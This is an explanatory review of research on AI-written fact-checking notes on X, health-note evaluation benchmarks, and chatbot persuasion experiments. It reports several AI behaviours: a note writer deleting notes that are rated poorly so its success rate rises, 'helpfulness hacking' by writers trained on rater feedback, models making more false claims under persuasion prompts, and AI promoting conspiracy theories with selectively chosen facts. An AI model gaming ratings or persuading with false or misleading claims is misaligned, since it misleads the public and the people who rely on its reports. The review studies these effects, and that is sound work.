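R Street Institute compared all AI accounts with all human writers from September 2025 to March 2026, and found a much larger gap in favour of AI. X published 18.0% of the notes by AI accounts and 8.9% of those by people. The institute also calculated a *verdict success rate*, which leaves out notes that X hadn't yet judged:

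verdict success rate = Helpful notes / (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

This share was 88.8% (5,673 of 6,391) for AI accounts and 68.5% (35,118 of 51,248) for people. R Street treats it as a measure of quality, but only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict, and notes that attract enough ratings for a verdict may not be typical of the rest.

Much of the gap may come from the choice of posts. In Li and Bakker's trial, people wrote notes on posts that users had flagged and the AI writer had judged misleading. X published 18.0% of those notes, about twice the rate for human notes in general. When people and AI write on the same posts, most of the difference that R Street found disappears or even reverses. People, unlike AI accounts, can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and 17.6% of human notes did so.

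AI writers can also raise their success rate by deleting notes that are doing badly. X's Community Writer does this automatically, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps many notes from reaching Not Helpful status. Any AI account in R Street's data that did the same would have a higher verdict success rate without writing better notes. R Street couldn't identify who ran the accounts, but the researcher Renée DiResta later reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

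The reasons raters gave in R Street's data resemble those in Li and Bakker's. Raters praised AI notes for addressing the claim and for their sources, and were less likely to call them biased or speculative than human notes. Their most common complaint was that the note wasn't needed. They ticked this reason in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. Some of the rejected notes were accurate. One correctly gave the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke. Another confirmed that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

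An accurate note can also fail because raters disagree politically. DiResta, who built an AI writer for claims about US elections, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The evidence was a screenshot of changing vote totals on the Associated Press website. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the rumour, and both people and AI systems wrote notes against it, but none of the notes became public.

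DiResta also found a reason generated notes may cite news outlets and fact-checkers so often. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her system often can't read an official's statement until a journalist or fact-checker has reported it. An AI writer may therefore cite the best source it could open, even if a person could have found a more direct one.

### What raters ask writers to change

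Contributors can write suggestions when they rate the AI drafts of Collaborative Notes, and these give more information than ticked boxes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. They used a language model to sort the suggestions by main purpose and checked a sample by hand.

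The largest group, 40.1%, challenged a claim in the note. Another 21.4% were about X's rules or whether the post needed a note. Only 15.7% asked for more context, and 7.3% criticised the sources. The rest mostly expressed personal opinions, objected to the use of AI or asked for changes to the wording. These raters were more than twice as likely to challenge a claim as to ask for more context, which is some evidence that raters care about accuracy, although a challenge can be mistaken. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

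The people making suggestions were also unusual. Those who rated Collaborative Notes had been in the programme longer than raters of other notes and had more extreme political factors. About 83% had earned the right to write notes themselves. Casual raters may pay less attention to individual claims than these raters did.

X's system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised sources and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 1.2% of personal opinions. Specific, usable suggestions were more than twice as likely to be adopted as unusable ones.

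De and colleagues then looked at 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion. Note intercepts rose more when the adopted suggestions included a challenge to a claim (by 0.085), a comment on policy (0.086) or a change of wording (0.081). The estimates for criticism of sources and requests for context were also positive but not statistically significant. This does not clearly support the idea that adding material raises ratings, but with so few revisions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

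It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the revisions. X's system replaces a note more readily when raters have judged it unhelpful. Some low scores are partly due to chance, so the next version would tend to score higher even if nothing important had changed. De and colleagues adjusted for the starting score when comparing kinds of suggestion, but not when they compared final versions with first drafts. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so different people often judged the two versions.

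Collaborative Notes rarely became public. X gave Helpful status to 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. A shortage of ratings is a likely cause. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number a note usually needs. More than three-quarters of the posts had no other note, so the success rate may also be low because few people cared to correct those posts.

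### A writer that learns from ratings

X's Community Writer uses ratings at almost every step. As Miller and colleagues describe it, a model first predicts which posts will probably get a Helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and write up to three drafts each. One is the version trained on what people had found helpful, and the other follows detailed instructions, which include making notes convincing, concise, objective and well sourced.

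The system selects the best draft from each version with the same small model that X uses to test new AI writers. In addition to the Helpfulness Rejector and the Screenshot Rejector described earlier, another filter compares the draft with 100 recent successful notes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a known mistake. After submission, another model checks the note's ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings. If the note hasn't succeeded after one or three hours, the system may try a revision, which can add new claims or better sources, or shorten the note.

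These steps remove most of the candidates. In June 2026, the largest stream contained 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649 of them, and the writers produced drafts for 76,787. Only 8,981 of the posts with drafts, fewer than one in eight, had a note submitted to human raters, and 946 received a note that became public.

Some of this selection should improve accuracy. The writers can search the web, and the Screenshot Rejector checks some of the sources. Raters also reject some false notes. Laprevotte cites earlier research in which community notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. But that research covered notes written before AI writers joined, and Miller and colleagues report how often their system's notes were approved without reporting how often they were true.

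Li and colleagues, some of whom run Community Notes, had warned about this in 2025. They proposed training AI writers with *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, in which a model predicts how different kinds of rater would judge a note. The system combines these predictions into an expected note intercept and trains the writer to increase it. They said a writer trained this way might learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. A capable model could gather impressive evidence for almost any claim. They suggested giving raters an AI critic, which searches for counter-evidence and checks whether a note misrepresents its sources, and a second AI that defends the note.

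A small invented example shows how training could amplify a slight preference for lists. Suppose half of a writer's drafts contain a list of examples. Drafts with a list win approval 15% of the time and drafts without one 10% of the time. Among approved notes, the odds of a list are then 1.5 to 1, so 60% have one. If developers train the next version to imitate the approved notes, 60% of its drafts will contain lists, and the same preference will raise the share among approved notes to 69%. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5:

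odds of a list after n rounds = 1.5ⁿ

After five rounds, 88% of approved notes contain a list, although raters' tastes haven't changed.

Whether this does harm depends on how well raters spot false examples. Suppose one list in five includes a false example. If raters never notice, the share of approved notes with a false example rises from 12% after the first round to about 18% after the fifth. If raters reject every list with a false example, they approve lists only 12% of the time. The preference for lists still grows, but more slowly, and no approved list contains a false example.

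## HealthNotes: when a well-written note passes for an accurate one

Raters on X can approve a note without opening its links. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 634 health notes that X's raters had found helpful, and judged that about a quarter cited irrelevant evidence or misrepresented what they cited. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. The finding about poor evidence is fairly solid, although the exact share depends on an AI checker. The conclusion about fluency goes further than the evidence, because they didn't measure how fluent the notes were.

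### How the benchmark works

HealthNotes is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems. An earlier version of the paper, by Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes how the researchers collected it. They used language models to pick out 30,791 English-language health notes, on topics including vaccines, diets and hoaxes. Raters had reached a verdict on only about 12% of these, rating 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful. All the links still worked in 634 of the Not Helpful notes. The researchers kept those and randomly selected 634 Helpful notes, for a total of 1,268.

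CrowdNotes+ is the system that Wu and colleagues built to write health notes faster, since half of the posts they studied had waited more than about 17 hours for a first verdict. In one mode, a language model writes a note from links that a person has supplied. In the other, it also searches for the evidence. Human and generated notes then go through the same three-step evaluation, which stops at the first failure:

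1. **Relevance.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the post and one passage from each cited page. The note passes if at least one passage helps readers to evaluate the post's claim.
2. **Correctness.** GPT-4.1 compares the note with the same passages. The note fails if it distorts any of them, for instance by exaggerating a finding.
3. **Helpfulness.** HealthJudge, a small medical language model that the researchers trained on raters' past verdicts, reads the post and the note without its links, and decides whether the note is helpful.

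"Correctness" here is narrower than accuracy. It covers whether a note represents its sources faithfully, but not whether the sources are right.

If R, C and H mean that a note passes the first, second and third steps, then

P(H) = P(H | C, R) × P(C | R) × P(R)

The vertical bar means "given". For any three events, this product is the probability that all three happen. It equals P(H) here only because Wu and colleagues don't count a note as helpful unless it has already passed the other two steps. The equation would fail for ordinary helpfulness ratings, since raters can approve a note with a useless source.

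The paper gives the results for human-written notes as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Notes remaining | Rated Helpful on X | Rated Not Helpful on X |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 634 | 634 |
| After the relevance step | 566 | 453 |
| After the correctness step | 477 | 281 |
| After the helpfulness step | 464 | 35 |

For the notes that raters had approved, the formula gives 0.973 × 0.843 × 0.893, or about 0.73. The first two steps removed 157 of these notes (25%), 68 for irrelevant evidence and 89 for misrepresenting it. (The paper's text puts the relevance failures at 11.7%, but its own table implies 10.7%.)

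Raters still gave accuracy some weight. Of the notes they rejected, 56% failed one of the first two steps, more than twice the rate among the notes they approved.

### A note about cancer

One post in HealthNotes repeated a claim by a doctor, Ryan Cole, that COVID-19 vaccines had caused a spike in cancer. A volunteer replied that there had "actually been a decline in cancer rates since covid-19 began" and linked to a study. The study found 7.3% fewer cancer cases than a year earlier, with cases falling steeply from March 2020 and recovering slowly.

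The note should pass the relevance step because the study provides background on cancer during the pandemic. It should fail the correctness step because the study counted diagnoses, while the note presents the fall as a decline in cancer itself. Other research suggests that many cancers went undetected for a while. *Decrease of cancer diagnosis during COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis, found 27% fewer new diagnoses from January to October 2020 than before the pandemic, and 61% fewer in April. According to *COVID-19 and Lung Cancer Interactions*, recorded lung cancer in the United States fell by 13.6% from 2019 to 2020 while the share of late-stage diagnoses rose, which is what delayed detection would produce.

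A note that fails the correctness step never reaches HealthJudge. If this note had, HealthJudge would probably have approved it, since it is short, clear and neutral, contradicts the post directly, and shows no sign of the mistake in its wording.

GPT-4.1 wrote a better note from the same link, describing a temporary fall in diagnoses probably caused by reduced access to healthcare. But the note also said there was no evidence that vaccines increase cancer rates, and the passage that Wu and colleagues print from the study doesn't mention vaccines. The fall in diagnoses also began months before the first vaccines were available. Even if fewer people were diagnosed with cancer in 2020, vaccines could in principle have caused cancer later, so the study doesn't refute Cole's claim. A comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people would be much better evidence. The relevance step requires only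 useful context, so a note can pass it without answering the post.

### What the failures reveal about raters

In Wu and colleagues' study, two experts reviewed the 89 notes that misrepresented their evidence and found three kinds of problem: claims that the sources didn't support, misreadings of the sources, and conclusions that were too broad. None of these is about style. The study doesn't show that fluency misled raters, because it didn't find that the failed notes were unusually fluent or that raters approved a polished version of a note more often than a clumsy one. Raters may have approved the notes because they didn't open the links, or because they already knew the post was false and cared mainly about the conclusion.

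The finding directly concerns only human raters, since the Helpful verdicts came from votes on X and HealthJudge wasn't given the 157 failed notes in the evaluation. But HealthJudge was trained on the same kind of verdict and has no access to a note's links, so it has probably picked up any tendency to approve well-written notes with poor sources. Its instructions list high-quality sources as a reason to approve a note, even though it can't check them.

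HealthJudge may also look more reliable in this evaluation than it is. Its accuracy, averaged over helpful and unhelpful notes, was 81% on 1,000 notes kept out of its training. On the human notes that reached it in HealthNotes, it agreed with raters on 97% of the helpful ones and 88% of the unhelpful ones. Wu and colleagues say that its training data included no notes from HealthNotes, but this is hard to reconcile with their counts. HealthNotes contains 634 rejected notes, and HealthJudge trained on 542. If both sets came from the same 742, they share at least 434. This overlap would affect only the helpfulness step, which came after GPT-4.1 had found the 157 failures.

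Software gave GPT-4.1 only one passage of a few hundred words from each page, the one most similar to the post, but the volunteer may have relied on a different paragraph. Wu and colleagues asked three graduate students to review 100 of GPT-4.1's correctness verdicts, and the majority agreed with 97. But the students read the model's reasoning and the same passages, so they were unlikely to notice when a missing paragraph supported the note.

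The correctness step also favors generated notes, because the models wrote only from the passages that GPT-4.1 later used to check them, while volunteers could use the whole page. For the posts with helpful notes, OpenAI's o3 model wrote its own notes from the volunteers' links. Among notes with relevant evidence, 98% of o3's passed the correctness step, compared with 84% of the volunteers', though some of that gap may come from this difference in how the notes were tested.

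When o3 used its own search, its notes passed all three steps 81% of the time across the benchmark, compared with 39% for human-written notes. The human figure is low partly because half of the human notes were chosen for having failed with raters. In the original pool, 80% of the notes with verdicts were rated helpful, and if the benchmark had the same proportion, the human figure would be about 60%. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, three people preferred o3's note to the human one 87% of the time. Specificity was one of the criteria they had to apply, much as completeness was in the GitSearch evaluation, so their preference isn't independent evidence that people like specific notes.

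### Supported and true

A note can be true even if its source doesn't support it. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note that cited only a general page on heart disease from the association, which didn't mention vaccines. It is hard to find a source showing that a warning was never given, so a note denying this one could be right even though the page proves nothing about the post.

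This may help explain why another study of health notes found far fewer problems. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes the medical study of vaccine notes mentioned earlier. Its reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of 205 notes entirely accurate and only 0.5% inaccurate. They assessed whether the notes were medically right, while GPT-4.1 assessed whether the notes matched their sources. The two samples also cover different topics and periods, so one result doesn't refute the other.

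*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation in health information: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. CrowdNotes+ mostly addresses the second, so a note that faithfully summarises a bad study could pass every step.

### Human and generated fact-checks of similar length

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about style. It compares professional fact-checks of 1,498 false claims from 2020 with articles on the same claims by three language models. The human articles averaged 765 words and the generated ones 335, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effects of style and length. The reader test therefore used only human articles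 of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. In these, the human articles averaged 351 words and the generated ones 334.

Ninety-nine Americans each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that AI had written any of them. Of the 495 responses, 62% favoured the generated article on each of clarity, inclusion of the necessary information, and persuasiveness. On persuasiveness, 29% favoured the human article and the rest had no preference. Strong preferences were more lopsided, with 25% for the generated article and 8% for the human one.

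Asked for their reasons, people praised the generated articles for five things:

- a focused presentation that began with the main point;
- an objective standpoint;
- a professional feel, with background and references to reputable organisations;
- accessible language;
- a calm tone.

The readers described some of the human articles as scattered, opinionated or angry, and complained about excessive or off-topic detail. They seem to have wanted relevant, well-organised information rather than simply more of it, and an article could feel complete to them without being exhaustive.

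People's impressions didn't match the researchers' automated measures, on which the generated articles scored as harder to read and lower in their use of evidence. The difference in measured evidence also didn't predict which article people found more informative (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.87 to 1.20, where 1 means no relationship). Software may measure evidence poorly, but this result gives no sign that people favored articles for using it.

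Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the articles in the test were accurate, so the study can't show that readers preferred false ones, though it's possible that they sometimes did. The models had to decide whether each claim was true before writing about it, and in the version used for the test they recognised about 94% of the false claims, so some generated articles may have supported a false claim. The researchers also warn that the models' references to reputable sources looked professional even when a citation was wrong or didn't exist.

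Matching the lengths makes it unlikely that readers just chose the longer article, but it also made the human sample less typical, because most professional fact-checks in the collection were outside the chosen range. Short fact-checks may be less polished than long ones.

People don't always prefer generated health information. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 emergency eye patients were about evenly split on whether they preferred discharge texts written by a GPT model or by clinicians. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients favoured the AI answers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of tone, structure, clarity or length.

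Medical training may not keep people from judging answers by their appearance. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that doctors' satisfaction with answers to difficult medical questions did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations.

### Is the gate too strict?

A note must pass the first two steps of CrowdNotes+, no matter how clear it is or how good its tone. One objection is that this rejects useful notes over small errors. GPT-4.1 was instructed to fail a note for a single distortion, however minor, and AI checkers can be pedantic. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), one LLM judge marked claims false mostly because of small rounding differences. Another marked any claim with a rounded number false until the researchers told it to allow rounding.

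A strict gate is most likely to reject notes that list examples, because each example is another statement that can fail the check. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to 2% of true statements, independently. A note with one true statement passes 98% of the time, but a note with five passes only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the time. If raters reward lists and the gate penalises them, the writer has opposing incentives, and neither depends much on whether the examples are true.

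The gate could also let a false example through. GPT-4.1 judged whether the note distorted a passage, so it might pass a note that wrongly added Lise Meitner to a list of Nobel laureates if the passage never mentioned her. The two experts found unsupported claims among the 89 failures, so the gate did catch some, but nobody counted how many it missed.

Some objections that seem pedantic are right. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) inserted false claims into documents and tested judges on answers to questions about those documents. Judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the inserted claim, which looked like false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of these cases, they found a different error in 22. Two others were labelling mistakes by the researchers, and one was unclear.

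The other objection is that the gate can only be as accurate as its checker. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with doctors' on whether 284 medical statements were supported by their cited sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus 88% of the time, while individual doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time. The checker was about as good as a doctor, but 12% disagreement is large when real errors are uncommon.

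The 566 approved notes with relevant evidence show how much this matters. Suppose the checker makes mistakes at the same rate e on faithful and unfaithful notes, and M notes really misrepresent their sources. The expected number of failures is (1 − e) × M + e × (566 − M). Setting this equal to the 89 observed failures gives

M = (89 − 566e) / (1 − 2e)

| Checker's error rate | Notes that really misrepresent their sources | False alarms among the 89 failures | Real misrepresentations missed |
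|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 77 | 15 | 2 |
| 12% | 28 | 65 | 3 |

An error rate of 3% would fit the students' review of GPT-4.1's verdicts. If the rate were 12%, as high as the disagreement rate in the other study, nearly three-quarters of the failures would be false alarms, and only about 4% of all approved notes would misrepresent their sources, instead of 14%. The 12% figure is pessimistic, because some of those disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. The two experts also studied all 89 failures and reached a consensus on what was wrong with them, which makes so many false alarms less likely.

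People can't always settle such cases either. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used LLM judges to find doubtful labels in fact-checking benchmarks, which its authors then reviewed by hand. They agreed with each other on only 52.4% of these cases, and identified 159 examples as ambiguous and 117 as mislabelled. Agreement would be higher on ordinary notes, because these cases were selected as doubtful, but a yes-or-no verdict will be unreliable for borderline notes.

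A developer can reduce the damage by sending failed notes to a person instead of deleting them. In both imperfect cases in the table, reviewing the 89 failed notes would uncover every false alarm and leave only two or three real misrepresentations among the notes that passed. The reviewer could also repair some notes. Replacing "cancer rates" with "cancer diagnoses" in the cancer note would correct the misreading of the study, although the note would still need better evidence to answer the post.

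## Persuasion trials: more factual claims, less accuracy

Raters approved of many health notes with poor evidence, but nobody measured whether those notes changed readers' minds. Experiments with chatbots have measured how much an AI system changes people's views and how many of its factual claims are accurate. In the largest of them, telling the AI to use facts made it more persuasive, but it also increased the share of false claims from some of the most persuasive models. In other experiments, AI systems used mostly accurate claims to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

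### Measuring persuasion and counting claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Participants rated a political position on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for it, and then rated it again on the same scales. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final attitude between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments used 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and tax, balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average.

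A computer randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was just to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt was to present a lot of facts and evidence, and other prompts were to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values.

GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. They call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. This count isn't adjusted for length, so a conversation twice as long with the same mix of material has twice the information density.

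Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and scored their accuracy. Their results correlated with the AI's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This is reassuring, but all the messages came from one model, and the researchers had chosen them to cover the whole range of accuracy evenly. Correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than in an ordinary one, where most messages are fairly accurate. A correlation also can't reveal a constant error, such as the AI scoring every claim ten points too low.

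### More claims, lower accuracy

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims and the persuasive effect had a correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight prompts.

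Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all their experimental conditions. They compared how well three models predicted people's final attitudes: a baseline without the number of claims, one with it, and one that also used a direct prediction of each condition's effect. The share explained is how far the number of claims closes the gap between the first and the last:

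share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) / (R² of best model − R² of baseline)

For example, if these R² values were 0.522, 0.500 and 0.550, the share would be 0.022/0.050, or 44%. The figure therefore describes differences between conditions, and most of the differences between individuals could have other causes.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the information prompt lowered this share for the most persuasive models.

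| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of errors rose by a larger factor than the error rate, because the model also made more claims. With the information prompt, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If we apply these percentages to 10 and 25 claims, accurate claims roughly doubled, from 8 to 16, while inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to more than 9.

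Two methods of training for persuasion had opposite effects on accuracy. In one, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. On the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the other, the researchers trained models to imitate earlier conversations that had been persuasive. This raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

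The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either. The errors look more like a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply.

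### Chance assigned the prompts, not the claims

Because the prompts were randomly assigned, we can be confident that the information prompt made the models more persuasive, increased the number of claims and lowered accuracy. The 0.30 points per claim and the 44% are correlations across conditions, because the number of claims in a conversation was not randomly assigned. The prompt may also have changed the length, structure or tone of the replies, and any of these could have persuaded people.

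The comparison of two versions of GPT-4o has a similar limit. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Participants got one version or the other at random, so the difference is real. But OpenAI had changed the training in undisclosed ways, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible, or whether the same one affected both persuasion and accuracy.

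The benefit of the information prompt also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same prompt in an experiment with 12,988 people on two US policies. On immigration, AI moved 19.6% of people to its side with the information prompt and 21.0% with a plain one. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9% and 13.3%. GPT-4.1 did much worse with the information prompt (12.7%) than with the plain one (17.1%). Newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply told to persuade, which might explain why the information prompt helped so little overall, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

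### When AI has to write as briefly as a person

Later experiments limited how much the AI could write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI systems against people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters. Its messages averaged 294 words, while theirs averaged 54.

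The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which removed its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. The researchers assigned the limit at random, but it changed the number of words, the pace and the number of claims together, so the drop can't be attributed to claims alone. In a separate analysis that included both words and claims, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

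After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, but were not significantly more persuasive. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 more claims should add only about half a point, so this result is consistent with claims either persuading people or having no effect.

Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

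Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut that Petty and Cacioppo studied.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

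### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Specific claims can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. In two experiments, belief in the theory, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control group. The first group's beliefs had not rebounded two months later.

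The AI's replies were often hundreds of words long and set out as lists with headings, so they resembled an extreme form of the enumerated correction. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from example conversations on 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. Even if the claims were independent, finding no false ones among 128 would be consistent with a true rate of false claims of up to about 2.3%. Claims from the same conversation are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

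*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what made these conversations work by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI remained effective when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when its goal was to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were about half as long. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons also worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning substantially weakened the effect. In an earlier version of the paper, this condition had a null effect.

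Relevant facts and arguments therefore seem to matter more than the conversation or its tone, and the speaker's identity may not matter much either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found no significant difference when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

The condition without facts removed examples, explanations and logical argument together, so it can't show which of them people needed. No condition compared many facts with few in replies of the same length. The shorter replies succeeded although they presumably contained fewer claims, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the political trials. The researchers made the groups in that experiment large enough to detect a halving of the effect, and could easily have missed a smaller loss.

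A list of accurate facts can also fail. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), within days of the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI, read a fact-checked list of 15 items with citations, or had a conversation about an unrelated topic.

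| Event | Fall in belief, AI conversation compared with unrelated chat | Fall in belief, AI conversation compared with list |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | 6.95 points | 5.60 points |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.48 points | 6.48 points |

Subtracting the second column from the first suggests that the list reduced belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. The list gave everyone the same facts about the event, while the AI could respond to each person's reasons for suspicion. The conversations also took longer and used other methods, such as questions and appeals for caution, so the comparison doesn't prove that tailoring made the difference. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

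### The same method in favour of a false belief

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In three experiments with versions of GPT-4o, an AI fact-checker scored the claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

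| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

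In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. People said the AI that argued for a theory gave them more new information, and they rated its arguments as stronger. But in the pooled data from all the experiments, including a fourth with newer models, the AI that argued against a theory got higher ratings overall.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote the theories by nearly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes refused or argued against them. It remained about as good at refuting them. This helps explain why the conspiracy experiments of 2024 found few errors while the political trials found many. There are plenty of true claims a model can use to refute a false theory, but there may be too few to support whatever position the researchers assign.

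Accurate claims can still mislead. Among the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, like the note that listed only punctual flights, and checking each claim separately would not catch this.

### From a conversation to a note

A fact-checking note contains far fewer claims than these conversations, but more claims per word. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, with about one checkable claim for every 50 words. Note B, on women and the Nobel Prize in Physics, names three winners in 20 words. None of the trials tested such a short text, so they can't show whether readers respond to the total number of claims or to the number per word.

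Estimates from the trials also disagree when applied to a note. At 0.30 points per claim, adding three examples to a note that has one should make it 0.9 points more persuasive. But the 2026 analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of the number of claims has the same effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and was associated with a 4.2-point increase, or 2.6 points per doubling. Going from one claim to four is two doublings, which would add 5.2 points. The two calculations fit long conversations reasonably well but differ almost sixfold for a note, so neither is a safe forecast.

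Some of the effect remains without a conversation. In the 2025 trials, people in some groups read a single 200-word message instead of chatting. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than these messages, so the messages had about 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect. But the messages were more than five times as long as the average generated note in Li and Bakker's trial on X. The participants were also paid to take part, while someone scrolling through X may give a note a few seconds.

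The political trials measured opinions, which can reasonably depend on many considerations. Someone deciding whether to support a tax might learn something useful from a tenth fact. When one counterexample refutes a claim, as with the Nobel post, further examples add less. The conspiracy experiments are closer to fact-checking in this respect, but the single message that worked there answered one person's reasons for believing a theory. A note has to use the same words for everyone, and some readers will have reasons it doesn't mention.

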